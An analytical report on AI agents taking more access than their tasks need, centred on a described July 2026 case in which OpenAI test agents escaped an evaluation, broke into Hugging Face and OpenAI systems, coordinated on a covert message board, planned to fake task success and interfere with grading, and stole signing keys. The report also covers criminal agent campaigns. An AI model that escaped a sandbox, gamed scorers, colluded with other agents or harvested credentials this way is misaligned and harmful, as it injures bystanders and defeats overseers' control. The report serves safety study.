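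Prewritten playbooks directed both scanning for weak systems and harvesting credentials. Techzine names two of the files, AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md. So the operator had ordered the credential collection and supplied written guidance for it.

The agents made decisions only about how to keep the harvest going, after the operator had decided to run it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents managed the vulnerability scanning themselves, and SiliconANGLE says troubleshooting ran without an operator.

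The credentials therefore count as ones the agents were ordered to take, unless the playbooks named particular kinds, such as cloud keys, and the agents also took others, such as employees' email passwords. Those others would be surplus access. To check, an investigator would have to compare the playbooks with a list of everything the agents took.

Even at the low end, two thousand credentials in six hours is more than five a minute. One person could hardly assess each of them, so the pace ruled out the kind of human review that GTG-1002 used. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told The Hacker News that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

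Google also described a server holding more than 23,800 secrets but did not link it to the operator of the six-hour campaign, so the figure is not evidence of how many secrets these agents took.

Mass harvesting doesn't require AI. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes a group that used ordinary automated scripts to extract credentials from web applications. The scripts collected what somebody had programmed them to collect and sent it to a server with a dashboard, where the group could browse it and see statistics on the credentials and machines. Google's agents seem to have done much the same job but recovered better from errors.

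### From two cloud credentials to a database

The intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026 at first appears far more selective. According to *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), the attacker entered through a marimo notebook, a tool data scientists use to write and run code, and found two cloud credentials on the machine. The attacker used these to list the secrets in a store in Amazon's cloud and retrieved one, a private key for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. The key gave access to a bastion, a server that controls entry to an internal network, and from there an AI agent reached an internal database.

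Sysdig's timeline of the attack runs for about 69 minutes from the first connection to the last database query, although Sysdig says the attack took under an hour. The 69 minutes include a 48-minute pause after the notebook session ended. The work on the bastion took 113 seconds.

The attacker took a single key from the store, which suggests restraint only if others were available. Clark doesn't say how many secrets the list contained or whether the stolen cloud credentials could have opened the others. The number of requests is also a misleading measure of how much was taken, because the attacker made 12 redundant requests to the store within 22 seconds, but Clark describes only one secret being retrieved.

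On the bastion, the agent's collection became much broader. It searched for stored passwords and keys, found and used a database password, and read another private key. In the database, it first requested a table named "credential" and then six tables together, including those for API keys (which programs use to identify themselves to online services), credentials and users.

How to sort all this depends on an objective that Sysdig could not see. The table compares two plausible ones.

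| Access taken | What it opened | If the objective was the database's contents | If the objective was credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cloud credentials | The store of secrets | On the route, at least in part | Ordered |
| SSH key from the store | The bastion | On the route | Ordered |
| Stored database password | The internal database | On the route | Ordered |
| Another private key on the bastion | Nothing that Clark reports | Held without use | Ordered |
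| API keys, credentials and user records | Nothing that Clark reports | Ordered | Ordered |

A third possibility is that the operator wanted something specific from the database, such as the contents of its "message" table. The API keys, credentials and user records would then also be more than the task needed.

Just before the agent searched the bastion for passwords, it left a comment in Chinese that Clark translates as "See what else we can do." An agent with one known target would have less reason to write this. Its early interest in the credential table suggests that it or its operator valued credentials for their own sake. But it also requested tables that appear to hold messages and workflows, so credentials weren't all it wanted.

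Clark argues that the agent guessed the table's name from its general knowledge of similar software, because nothing on the bastion identified the application behind the database. But the agent had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier, so it may have read the name there. A guess would be good evidence that the agent itself decided to look for credentials, though it could also have guessed where they were stored after being ordered to find them.

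Sysdig also had to infer that an agent was involved. Its evidence includes the comment, the formatting of the commands for another program to read, and the reuse of values that had appeared moments before. Clark concedes that a well-written script could show some of these signs but thinks the combination points clearly to an AI model.

### A human attacker on the same route

Four months later, Sysdig watched a person carry out almost the same attack. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker exploited the same flaw in marimo, took cloud credentials from two places on the machine, used one of them to retrieve an SSH key, and logged in to a bastion. Sysdig found no sign of a language model at any stage. The final run took eight seconds, but the attacker had spent about four hours writing and debugging the tools for it.

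A person who wanted to get from the notebook to the bastion took the same kinds of access, because the route went through them. This weakens any claim that the May agent took the cloud credentials and the key out of a habit peculiar to AI. Sysdig recommends restricting a notebook's cloud credentials so that they cannot read the bastion's key, which would close this route to both humans and agents.

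The comparison doesn't cover what the agent did after reaching the bastion, when its collection became broad. It also includes only one person, who can't serve as a baseline for human attackers in general.

The September machine was probably a decoy. Sysdig had planted a file on it with an instruction that an AI model would tend to obey and a person would ignore, and companies don't normally leave such traps on systems they depend on. If the May machine was a decoy too, the stolen records may have belonged to nobody, and Sysdig would have chosen what the agent could find, as Irregular did at MegaCorp.

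Nineteen days after the May intrusion, an agent attacked another vulnerable marimo notebook. Clark describes in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* how the agent broke out of its container, gained more privileges and accessed Kubernetes credentials. Depending on their privileges, such credentials can give access to much more than a single database password does. This is further evidence that agents look for credentials during real attacks, but the operator's instructions to the agent are again missing.

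### Why thieves want every password

An intruder who wants one file has no use for more passwords after opening it, but a thief who sells access can always use more, because each additional one may sell for as much as the first.

Thieves make money from stolen credentials in several ways. The Hacker News describes a separate criminal group, TeamPCP, that steals credentials by tampering with software that developers download. It sells what it steals or works with gangs that extort the victims. Other thieves use the access themselves. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud account, leaving the victim with the bill. It also reports that marketplace prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026.

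Cheap agents make even low-value credentials worth taking. Suppose a working account sells for $5 and a thief sells one in every ten taken, so each brings in 50 cents on average. In Happe and Cito's tests, an account cost $17.47 in model fees with o1 as planner, far more than the thief would earn from it, but only 11 cents with Gemini 3 Flash. Costs on real networks will differ, but a fall of that size can make it profitable to take every account instead of only the valuable ones.

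If a criminal orders an agent to collect every credential it finds, all of those credentials are part of the objective. Without such an order, credentials beyond what the task needs are surplus access, even if the criminal is glad to have them.

Resale also makes it harder to predict how far the harm from stolen credentials will spread. The buyer decides how to use a credential and may have no connection to the original attack, and the thief can keep a copy and sell it again. Even if the thief wanted only money, the stolen passwords could still put the victim at risk in other ways.

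### Why spies keep access for later

Spies may not know what information they will want later. A government agency that holds no interesting documents today could be handling a treaty in six months, and an account that still works would save the spies a second break-in. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed lasting access to other teams once the first operation had collected its intelligence. Claude's records of the stolen credentials made these handovers easier, and the next team might have needed a password that the first had no use for.

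Passwords also stop working as people change them or leave their jobs. If each stolen password has a 10% chance of being changed in any month, a single password has a 28% chance of still working after a year. A spy with five has an 81% chance that at least one still works, assuming the changes are independent. The changes won't be independent if the victim discovers the intrusion and resets every password at once, which is one reason a spy would also want a hidden account.

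Some spies give up access they could keep, as the SVR did with most of its SolarWinds backdoors. Keeping access for later is most useful at organisations the spies have chosen to target.

GTG-1002's operators clearly valued lasting access, so they likely ordered Claude to keep spare credentials. But this doesn't prove that they ordered it to keep every credential it did.

### Matching orders to actions

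Better evidence is starting to appear. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' own computers, where the attackers had run Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) combines evidence from the victim of one attack with the operator's leaked logs. It also reports very rapid growth in successful attacks by agents during November 2026, so investigators should have more cases to study.

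With records from both sides, an investigator can check whether a request came before each theft. A theft without a prior request may be the agent's own choice. The records need to include the playbooks and any standing instructions as well as the chat. In Google's case, an investigator who read only the operator's simple prompt could easily have mistaken a written order for the agents' own choice.

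## The Hugging Face intrusion: access taken and access used

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. Investigators had the agents' transcripts from OpenAI, Hugging Face's own logs, and some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in, so in this case the agents were not following a hidden instruction to carry it out.

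### What the agents were asked to do

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks based on real software flaws. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale attributes the set to a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and its academic and industry partners. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to turn into a working attack. As proof, the agent submits a flag that it should be able to get only by breaking into the system protecting the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products.

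Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw, though real, was useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on their improvised message board.

The only honest option for an agent with an impossible task was to report that it had failed, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up.

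### From the exercises to Hugging Face

The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for them. On 8 July some of them began using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet. The next day an agent took over a program hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service, where somebody had left it open to anyone. The program belonged to CyberGym, an older hacking benchmark of the same Berkeley lineage, and the agents used it as their base for the rest of the campaign.

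Agents in several test runs had guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and checked that the accounts could upload files. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return private files, which contained credentials for the production systems that serve real users. Later that day agents were running their own programs on Hugging Face's workers, the servers that process uploaded datasets.

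Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) follows Hugging Face's timeline through that evening. Delinea sells credential-management software, so it has an interest in blaming credentials, but its account is detailed. The agents were reading an internal database six minutes after they took full control of a production machine. They had collected the cluster's stored keys within another hour and a half, and they had administrator rights on other clusters less than three hours after taking the machine.

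On 12 July the agents copied private data. On 13 July they proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, and the security team cut them off.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion.

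Hugging Face counts 17,613 recovered actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Most achieved nothing. By Delinea's count, only 271 belonged to the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems, so the number of actions is a poor measure of access.

### The ledger

The table lists the main access that agents gained at Hugging Face and sorts it by how it relates to the assigned objective of solving ExploitGym tasks. It draws mostly on OpenAI's report and Delinea. The messaging entry also uses Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation by outside researchers who pieced together files the agents had left in public.

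| Access | What it opened | Use | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 exposed user credentials | Users' accounts, with the right to upload | An agent tested them and shared them | Tried |
| 41 production workers | Stored passwords, temporary cloud credentials, an internal database | Agents ran programs on all 41 and read the database | Tried |
| Root, meaning full control, on at least one production machine | Every program and credential on the machine | Agents used it to read the cluster's secrets | Tried |
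| One stored object with 136 keys | The internal network, the clusters and other services | Agents used at least two keys | Two tried, the rest held without use as far as Delinea reports |
| Credential for the cluster access system | A list of about 54 clusters, with administrator rights on some | Agents copied the list and used the rights | Tried |
| VPN credentials | The internal network and a way to protected source code | Agents enrolled devices 181 times | Tried |
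| Cloud credentials | Storage and a view of Hugging Face's cloud systems | Agents mapped what they could reach | Tried |
| Code-repository credentials | Private source code, with permission to change it | Agents downloaded four repositories and proposed a change | Tried |
| Messaging credentials | The company's internal Slack | Agents searched it for information about their evaluation | Tried |
| A signing key | The power to issue valid identity tokens | Agents forged tokens and read private data | Tried |

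None of the access in the Hugging Face intrusion counts as ordered or on the route. The task was to attack one program inside the test environment, which did not include Hugging Face. A stolen solution might have earned a pass, but OpenAI wanted to measure the agent's own attack. "Tried" is a generous label for this access because it could not have led to the assigned result.

The agents obtained little for their exercises compared with all this. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. It first described these as the set of challenge solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym, and skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* preserves that version. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a more cautious wording, that the datasets' "names and files suggest a connection" to the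 challenges. Even if these datasets had been the assigned target, much of what the agents took and did would still exceed what the task needed. The signing key would count as part of the route to the target, since OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a large private CyberGym file, but the Slack search and the proposed code change would not.

Within about two days, the agents had used nearly every kind of credential they took. The exception is the object with 136 keys. Delinea identifies two that mattered, the VPN key and the credential for the cluster access system. As many as 134 others may have gone unused, but the agent got all 136 in a single read, so the unused keys are only weak evidence that agents habitually take more than they need.

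The repeated access is harder to explain by need. One worker was enough to get the first production credentials, but the agents went on to run programs on 41 workers. Hatagale reports that they had full control of eleven machines, with programs on them that restarted themselves. Part of the reason is that many agents were working at once, and each new test environment started empty and had to connect again.

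Some of the credential collection was automatic. OpenAI describes a control program, written by one of the agents, that ran on the captured workers. Each time it started on one, it uploaded that machine's temporary cloud credentials and a description of the machine. The agent that wrote it had made a single choice to collect credentials from every machine it ran on, so no agent had to decide whether each worker's credentials were needed. NotPetya also took credentials automatically, but people had built it to do so.

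Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. An intruder that doesn't know where the useful files are has a reason to find out what each credential opens. Swarm traces reports that an agent called credentials and server resources "LOOT". Human testers commonly use the word for whatever they bring back, so it doesn't necessarily imply greed.

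### Two accounts of administrator access

According to OpenAI's summary, its agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected Kubernetes cluster and created a privileged container in another. However, OpenAI's detailed account describes the access to the first cluster as "read-only inventory access". Hugging Face's account, as relayed by Delinea, describes a much worse intrusion. The company had given its cluster access system a single credential for many clusters, and had tied that credential to the built-in group whose members bypass all permission checks. The agents used the credential to get cluster administrator rights on two clusters within one second, and they reached most of the others the same way.

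Some of the gap may come from the difference between what an identity did and what it could have done. An agent that only lists a cluster's contents has used read-only access, but if its rights are unlimited, it could have deleted everything. The rights matter more for collateral reach, and Hugging Face was better placed to know what its own credential allowed. OpenAI's report also mentions "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters", which is closer to Hugging Face's version than the report's own summary is.

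The access system returned a list of 54 clusters, but neither company says that agents controlled all of them.

The accounts also differ on how the signing key was used. According to Delinea, Hugging Face had seen the forged tokens used to read only the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent used one to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. If OpenAI is right, an agent actually used the key to take somebody else's data. The file may be part of the five datasets, so the two companies could still agree on the total.

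### What the task needed and what the agents believed

Hugging Face inferred from the traces that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' own reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

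ExploitGym generates its flags with a formula, which agents worked out within hours of setting up their message board on 8 July. One agent later took a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the formula. From then on, an agent could calculate the flag for its own task, even if the task was impossible. This was more than two days before any agent got into Hugging Face's production systems.

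The agents didn't trust the shortcut of submitting a calculated flag, because they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read each transcript and reject a flag that the agent had not captured through the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so an agent that submitted its calculated flag would have passed.

Because of this belief, the agents thought that knowing the answer made their position worse. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to notice the flag appearing too early in the transcript. A poisoned agent thought it needed to fake a proper success and hide what it had seen. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to do this, including replacing the target program, altering transcripts and interfering with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this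 work.

How much of the access the agents needed depends on the standard used. The task as OpenAI set it required nothing outside the test environment. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the smallest set of actions that fulfils a solvable task is work on the target program, and an impossible task has no such set. A passing score required only the formula. Access to Hugging Face served a purpose only if the agents' belief about the scorer was true, or if they had to act as though it were.

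Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the check exists. It would then expect the calculated flag to have only a 10% chance of passing, and any access that might improve those odds would seem worth having. In fact the flag was certain to pass, so nothing at Hugging Face could have improved its chances.

The agents' belief was wrong but understandable, since they had taken it from the benchmark's own paper. Hugging Face was a poor place to test it because OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure. The benchmark's files could at best show how its makers meant the scoring to work, not whether OpenAI had turned on the check.

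METR's evidence about motive is better than Hugging Face's because it includes the agents' reasoning. But the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR says those agents were often unreliable. The roughly 700 attackers may also have had different motives. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online, and some of them copied private CyberGym files.

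None of this quite meets the test for a habit, which requires that the agents had an easier, permitted route. Calculating the flag was easier, but it was cheating, and the agents thought it would fail. Reporting failure was easy and permitted, but it would not have earned a pass. The mistake about scoring explains why the access looked useful to the agents, but not why they were willing to take it. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, and Swarm traces reports that they ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive.

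### The message board

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared one package store, and some noticed traces of others installing software there. On the evening of 8 July an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task began leaving messages in the store to ask for help with an impossible exercise. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

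Agents used credentials that other agents had posted on the board. The agent that found the 14 user credentials posted them there for agents in later tests. Agents also posted a production credential they had taken from a Hugging Face worker. An agent in a separate test used it to obtain a working pair of cloud storage credentials and reported its success on the board. Another agent used a shared production credential, which it had obtained without needing to break into anything, to read ten protected rows from a dataset.

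When agents share credentials, all of them can use what any one of them finds. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a useful credential. Working alone, about seven of them would have one on average, but if they shared, there would be a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰) that at least one would succeed and all 700 would have one. The real agents' chances weren't independent, since many looked in the same places, but a rare find would still reach everyone.

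Sharing also removes an intruder's natural stopping point, because an agent collecting for a group can always suppose that another agent's task needs what its own does not. METR found agents that risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others.

Some agents took assignments from other agents. A second agent, which had the same exercise as the board's founder, became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, by METR's estimate. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. These assignments did not come from the operator, just as the lead agent's at MegaCorp did not, so any access an agent took to carry them out still counts as surplus.

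METR says that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. They were hardly representative, because the agents that found the board were usually stuck on an impossible task and already looking for a way to cheat. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the main board were 6% of them. The rest may have been less inclined to cheat or may never have found the board.

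### The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol

Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI describes the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it was training it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. These agents found the 14 user credentials, took the first credentials from a production worker, wrote the control program and took full control of a production machine. They also used the access to Hugging Face's VPN, cloud systems, source code and Slack.

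GPT-5.6 Sol's agents did less and partly used what others had found. One checked some exposed user credentials and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated a known attack on a different worker and got that machine's temporary credentials. A third copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. A Sol agent also read the ten protected rows with a credential from the board.

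Sol's agent on the worker also tried to list more of the cluster and to read its stored secrets, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked both requests. It ended up with less access than the research model's agents because they had found a way to get stronger identities, not because Sol showed restraint.

We also can't calculate rates from these lists without knowing how many runs each model had and how long they lasted. Sol's low rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise doesn't settle the matter, because a different group of agents shared access there under different conditions. OpenAI's training for persistence is a plausible reason for the research model's larger role, but the company's research systems provide better evidence on this than the intrusion does.

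### Bystanders, copied data and the clean-up

The agents were using other people's accounts before they got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Delinea, OpenAI identified four accounts on four outside services, all accessed with credentials already exposed publicly. The agents used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. From 9 to 13 July, one stranger's account held attack files and credentials stolen from Hugging Face. Whoever was behind the CyberGym program on Modal also lost control of its container, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

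None of these people had agreed to take part in a test. In August, Schneier on Security asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. It compared the incident with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Intent may be the obstacle to charges, since OpenAI did not mean for its agents to leave the test environment.

Agents copied private data out of Hugging Face and sometimes put it where others could find it. One downloaded a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. Others placed rows from private datasets in public repositories. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 files that the agents left in such places.

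The Swarm traces researchers decoded over 80,000 pieces of attack material, including Hugging Face keys, from public web links that were still open more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face had not known about this list, but it told the researchers that it had revoked the keys in July. Revoking the keys protected the company even from copies it never found, but private data can't be revoked and stays readable wherever a copy survives.

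Like the agencies whose systems had run the SolarWinds backdoor, Hugging Face had to respond to access the intruders might have had as well as access they used. It replaced all the credentials its infrastructure relied on, including those on clusters the agents never entered. It rebuilt the compromised machines, shut down the cluster access system to replace it, and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. It also advised its users, including those whose data nobody had touched, to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

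Developers build on the models and software packages that Hugging Face distributes, so an agent with permission to change Hugging Face's source code might have reached all of those developers. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, and noze reports that the published packages match their expected fingerprints. The agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change, as OpenAI's report describes, but the change was never merged into the product. They read the internal database without writing to it, and network records rule out bulk copying. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

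It is doubtful how much of this was restraint. Hatagale credits the agents with "deliberate restraint" because they made their destructive cloud requests in a test mode, which checks whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. But Hugging Face's permissions also blocked every change they attempted in its cloud systems, along with 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys. Two attempts to reach the main production database timed out because the network blocked them. Where permissions allowed changes, the agents created privileged containers, enrolled devices in the VPN and edited source code.

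## OpenAI's research systems: why the agents kept collecting

While some of its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, others were taking over OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats the takeover as a separate chain of events. The case is useful for examining why agents collect access, because OpenAI has also published some of its findings from reviewing its models' training.

### Three takeovers of the package store

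The agents mainly targeted Artifactory, the package store, for which they shared one ordinary credential. On 26 June 2026, agents working on hacking exercises found a flaw that let them turn this credential into an administrator's, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. By 29 June they were running their own programs on the store.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

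On 9 July an agent tried to complete its exercise by replacing the store's copy of a trusted program with its own version, which the machine it had to attack might then load. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the altered copy.

The agents regained administrator rights over the store on 13 July, when they stole its signing key and forged an administrator's token. METR wasn't sure whether or how the agents used these rights. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents used a forged credential half an hour later to list the store's users, groups, permissions and licences.

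In the third takeover, on 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw to escape from the store's container and take full control of the machine it ran on. They then moved through connected systems and became cluster administrators. They also took tokens for the service that held OpenAI's cloud secrets, the service that managed identities, and the system that built and tested software. They used these tokens to read 956 secrets, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. They also changed cloud settings in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

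The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 that day. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. Early the next morning its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

### The key that earlier agents left behind

Some of the agents that attacked on 19 July ran on a different model from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It was an internal model from the same family as Astra, with its own post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. In a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in, these agents found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. They decrypted the key and made themselves administrators again.

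The agents of 13 July used a stolen key for little more than an inventory. Six days later, another model's agents used the same key to gain control of the store. The danger of surplus access therefore can't be judged only by how the first agents used it, because it depends partly on who uses it next, as it did with the GitHub token that an agent published during AISI's exercise.

The key also made the agents harder to remove, because they could issue themselves a new administrator credential at any time and didn't need to keep a hidden program on the store. If staff deleted all 22 accounts, any agent with the key could create another. After OpenAI revoked credentials and rebuilt the store in early July, the agents needed about a week to regain administrator rights. After the theft on 13 July, which OpenAI hadn't yet noticed, the key kept working.

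OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier agents left the key for others on purpose. They may have, since METR found that agents often passed on their findings as their runs were ending. Or they may have stored the key for their own use and never removed it.

### How the access sorts

The table sorts the access against the assigned objective of solving hacking exercises inside the test environment.

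| Access | What it opened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator token for the store, 26 June | Control of the store and a way to run programs on it | Tried |
| Signing key and forged token, 13 July | The store's administrator functions | Tried |
| The same key, 19 July | New administrator credentials on demand | Tried |
| 22 administrator accounts | Administrator rights that outlast a single run | Held without use, as far as OpenAI reports |
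| Cluster administrator rights | The cluster's containers and the machines under them | Tried |
| Tokens for the secrets, identity and build services | The 956 secrets and some cloud settings | Tried, at least in part |
| 956 secrets | The store, the monitoring tool and other services | Mostly held without use, as far as OpenAI reports |

"Tried" is as generous a description here as it was at Hugging Face, with one possible exception. At 16:50 on 19 July, an agent confirmed that it had full control of the container for its own exercise. At 17:34, an agent captured an exercise's flag with a working attack on the target program, which OpenAI describes as solving the intended challenge. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same agent did both or whether the earlier access helped.

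The 956 secrets are stronger evidence of broad collection than the 136 keys at Hugging Face, which came in a single object that an agent could only read whole. The attacker that Sysdig watched in May retrieved only one secret from a similar store. But a short script can read 956 secrets as easily as one, so taking them all may have been a single decision.

The spare accounts are easier to excuse, because many agents were working at once and each may have made its own administrator account, though a single intruder needs only one. Some may also have been backups. CISA's red team took extra accounts in case defenders locked the first, and OpenAI had already locked its agents out once.

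### Searching for an unknown route

Uncertainty about which credential will help is the most innocent explanation for all this collecting, as it was for the intruder with forty passwords.

METR's evidence partly supports this. Its investigators had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the hour when the most agents joined, allowing several motives per agent. According to the labels, 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These agents were looking for specific things, even if in the wrong place.

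However, 66 of the 100 also had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. METR didn't check the labels in detail, so the figures are rough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had been given an exploit challenge and had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

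Searching for a route to a target doesn't explain why an agent keeps collecting credentials after it has stopped pursuing that target. Almost no theft would count against the explanation if it also covered searching on behalf of hundreds of other agents, any of which might need any credential. A fair test requires an agent that knows it already has what it needs. The agent that captured the flag on 19 July might be one, but OpenAI hasn't published that agent's reasoning, and METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

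### Training that rewarded probing

Agents may also collect access because training reinforced this behavior. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, then adjusts it to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely.

OpenAI gives an example from the training of models involved in the incident. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time read exactly noon on 22 April 2025. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with root privileges, and used them to take full control of the machine. It then changed the time and earned a reward for doing so.

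The agent used root access here because it found no other way to do what the instruction demanded. It needed that access for only one timestamp, but the access also opened everything else on the machine. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it into its answer and earned a reward for that too.

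Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task that it can't complete with the tools provided. In 95 attempts it stops and reports the problem, which scores nothing. In the other five it probes for extra access. Two of those succeed and score 1 point each, and three fail and score nothing. A common training method compares each attempt with the average score, here 0.02. The probing attempts average 0.4, which is 0.38 above that, while honest stopping scores 0.02 below it. The training therefore unintentionally makes probing more likely and honesty slightly less likely.

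OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and found that out-of-bounds probing and cheating both became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face attacker. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

The model may even have practised on the systems its agents later attacked. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from an August talk by OpenAI. According to it, OpenAI began training its "highly persistent" model on 11 June, after agents had learned to exchange messages through Artifactory and use it to reach the internet.

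This explanation is the best documented, but a rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. The model was also becoming more capable, which can help it find more openings. To separate the effect of the rewards from that of capability, OpenAI would have to train a second copy without rewarding successful probing and compare the two models. It has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which may eventually provide a rough version of this test.

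The training data also concern the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, not the agents that reused the signing key, which had different post-training. Experimental models were not the only ones that tended to cheat, though. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently assess its abilities.

### Copying human intruders

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including hacking guides and accounts of past break-ins. Many human testers treated domain administrator rights as the goal, so a model trained on their work might seek equivalent rights whether or not the task needs them.

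The events of 19 July look a lot like a human intrusion. In the passage from OpenAI's talk that Willison quotes, the agents gain root access on one machine, harvest credentials, move to other machines and finally gain administrator access to the cluster. OpenAI also compares the agents' behavior to coordinated attacks by human groups.

The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because the layout of the systems would lead any intruder to take much the same path, as Sysdig's two marimo cases suggest. Even someone who had never read a hacking guide would have to get from the container to the machine, and from there to the cluster.

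Imitation also doesn't explain the timestamp case well. The agent was doing an office-style chore and had no reason to act like an intruder, although it could have been copying system administrators, who routinely use root access. Some of what the agents did, such as risking their own tasks to run experiments for the group, has no obvious human example to copy.

Imitation may well explain the agents' techniques and vocabulary. A developer could test whether it also explains why they collect unneeded credentials by training a model without writing about intrusions and checking whether it still takes more than it needs. OpenAI reports no such experiment.

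### Power as a means to most goals

The most general explanation comes from Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers prevented it, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. On this view, an agent would seek administrator rights because they are useful for many different goals, just as money is useful to people with very different plans.

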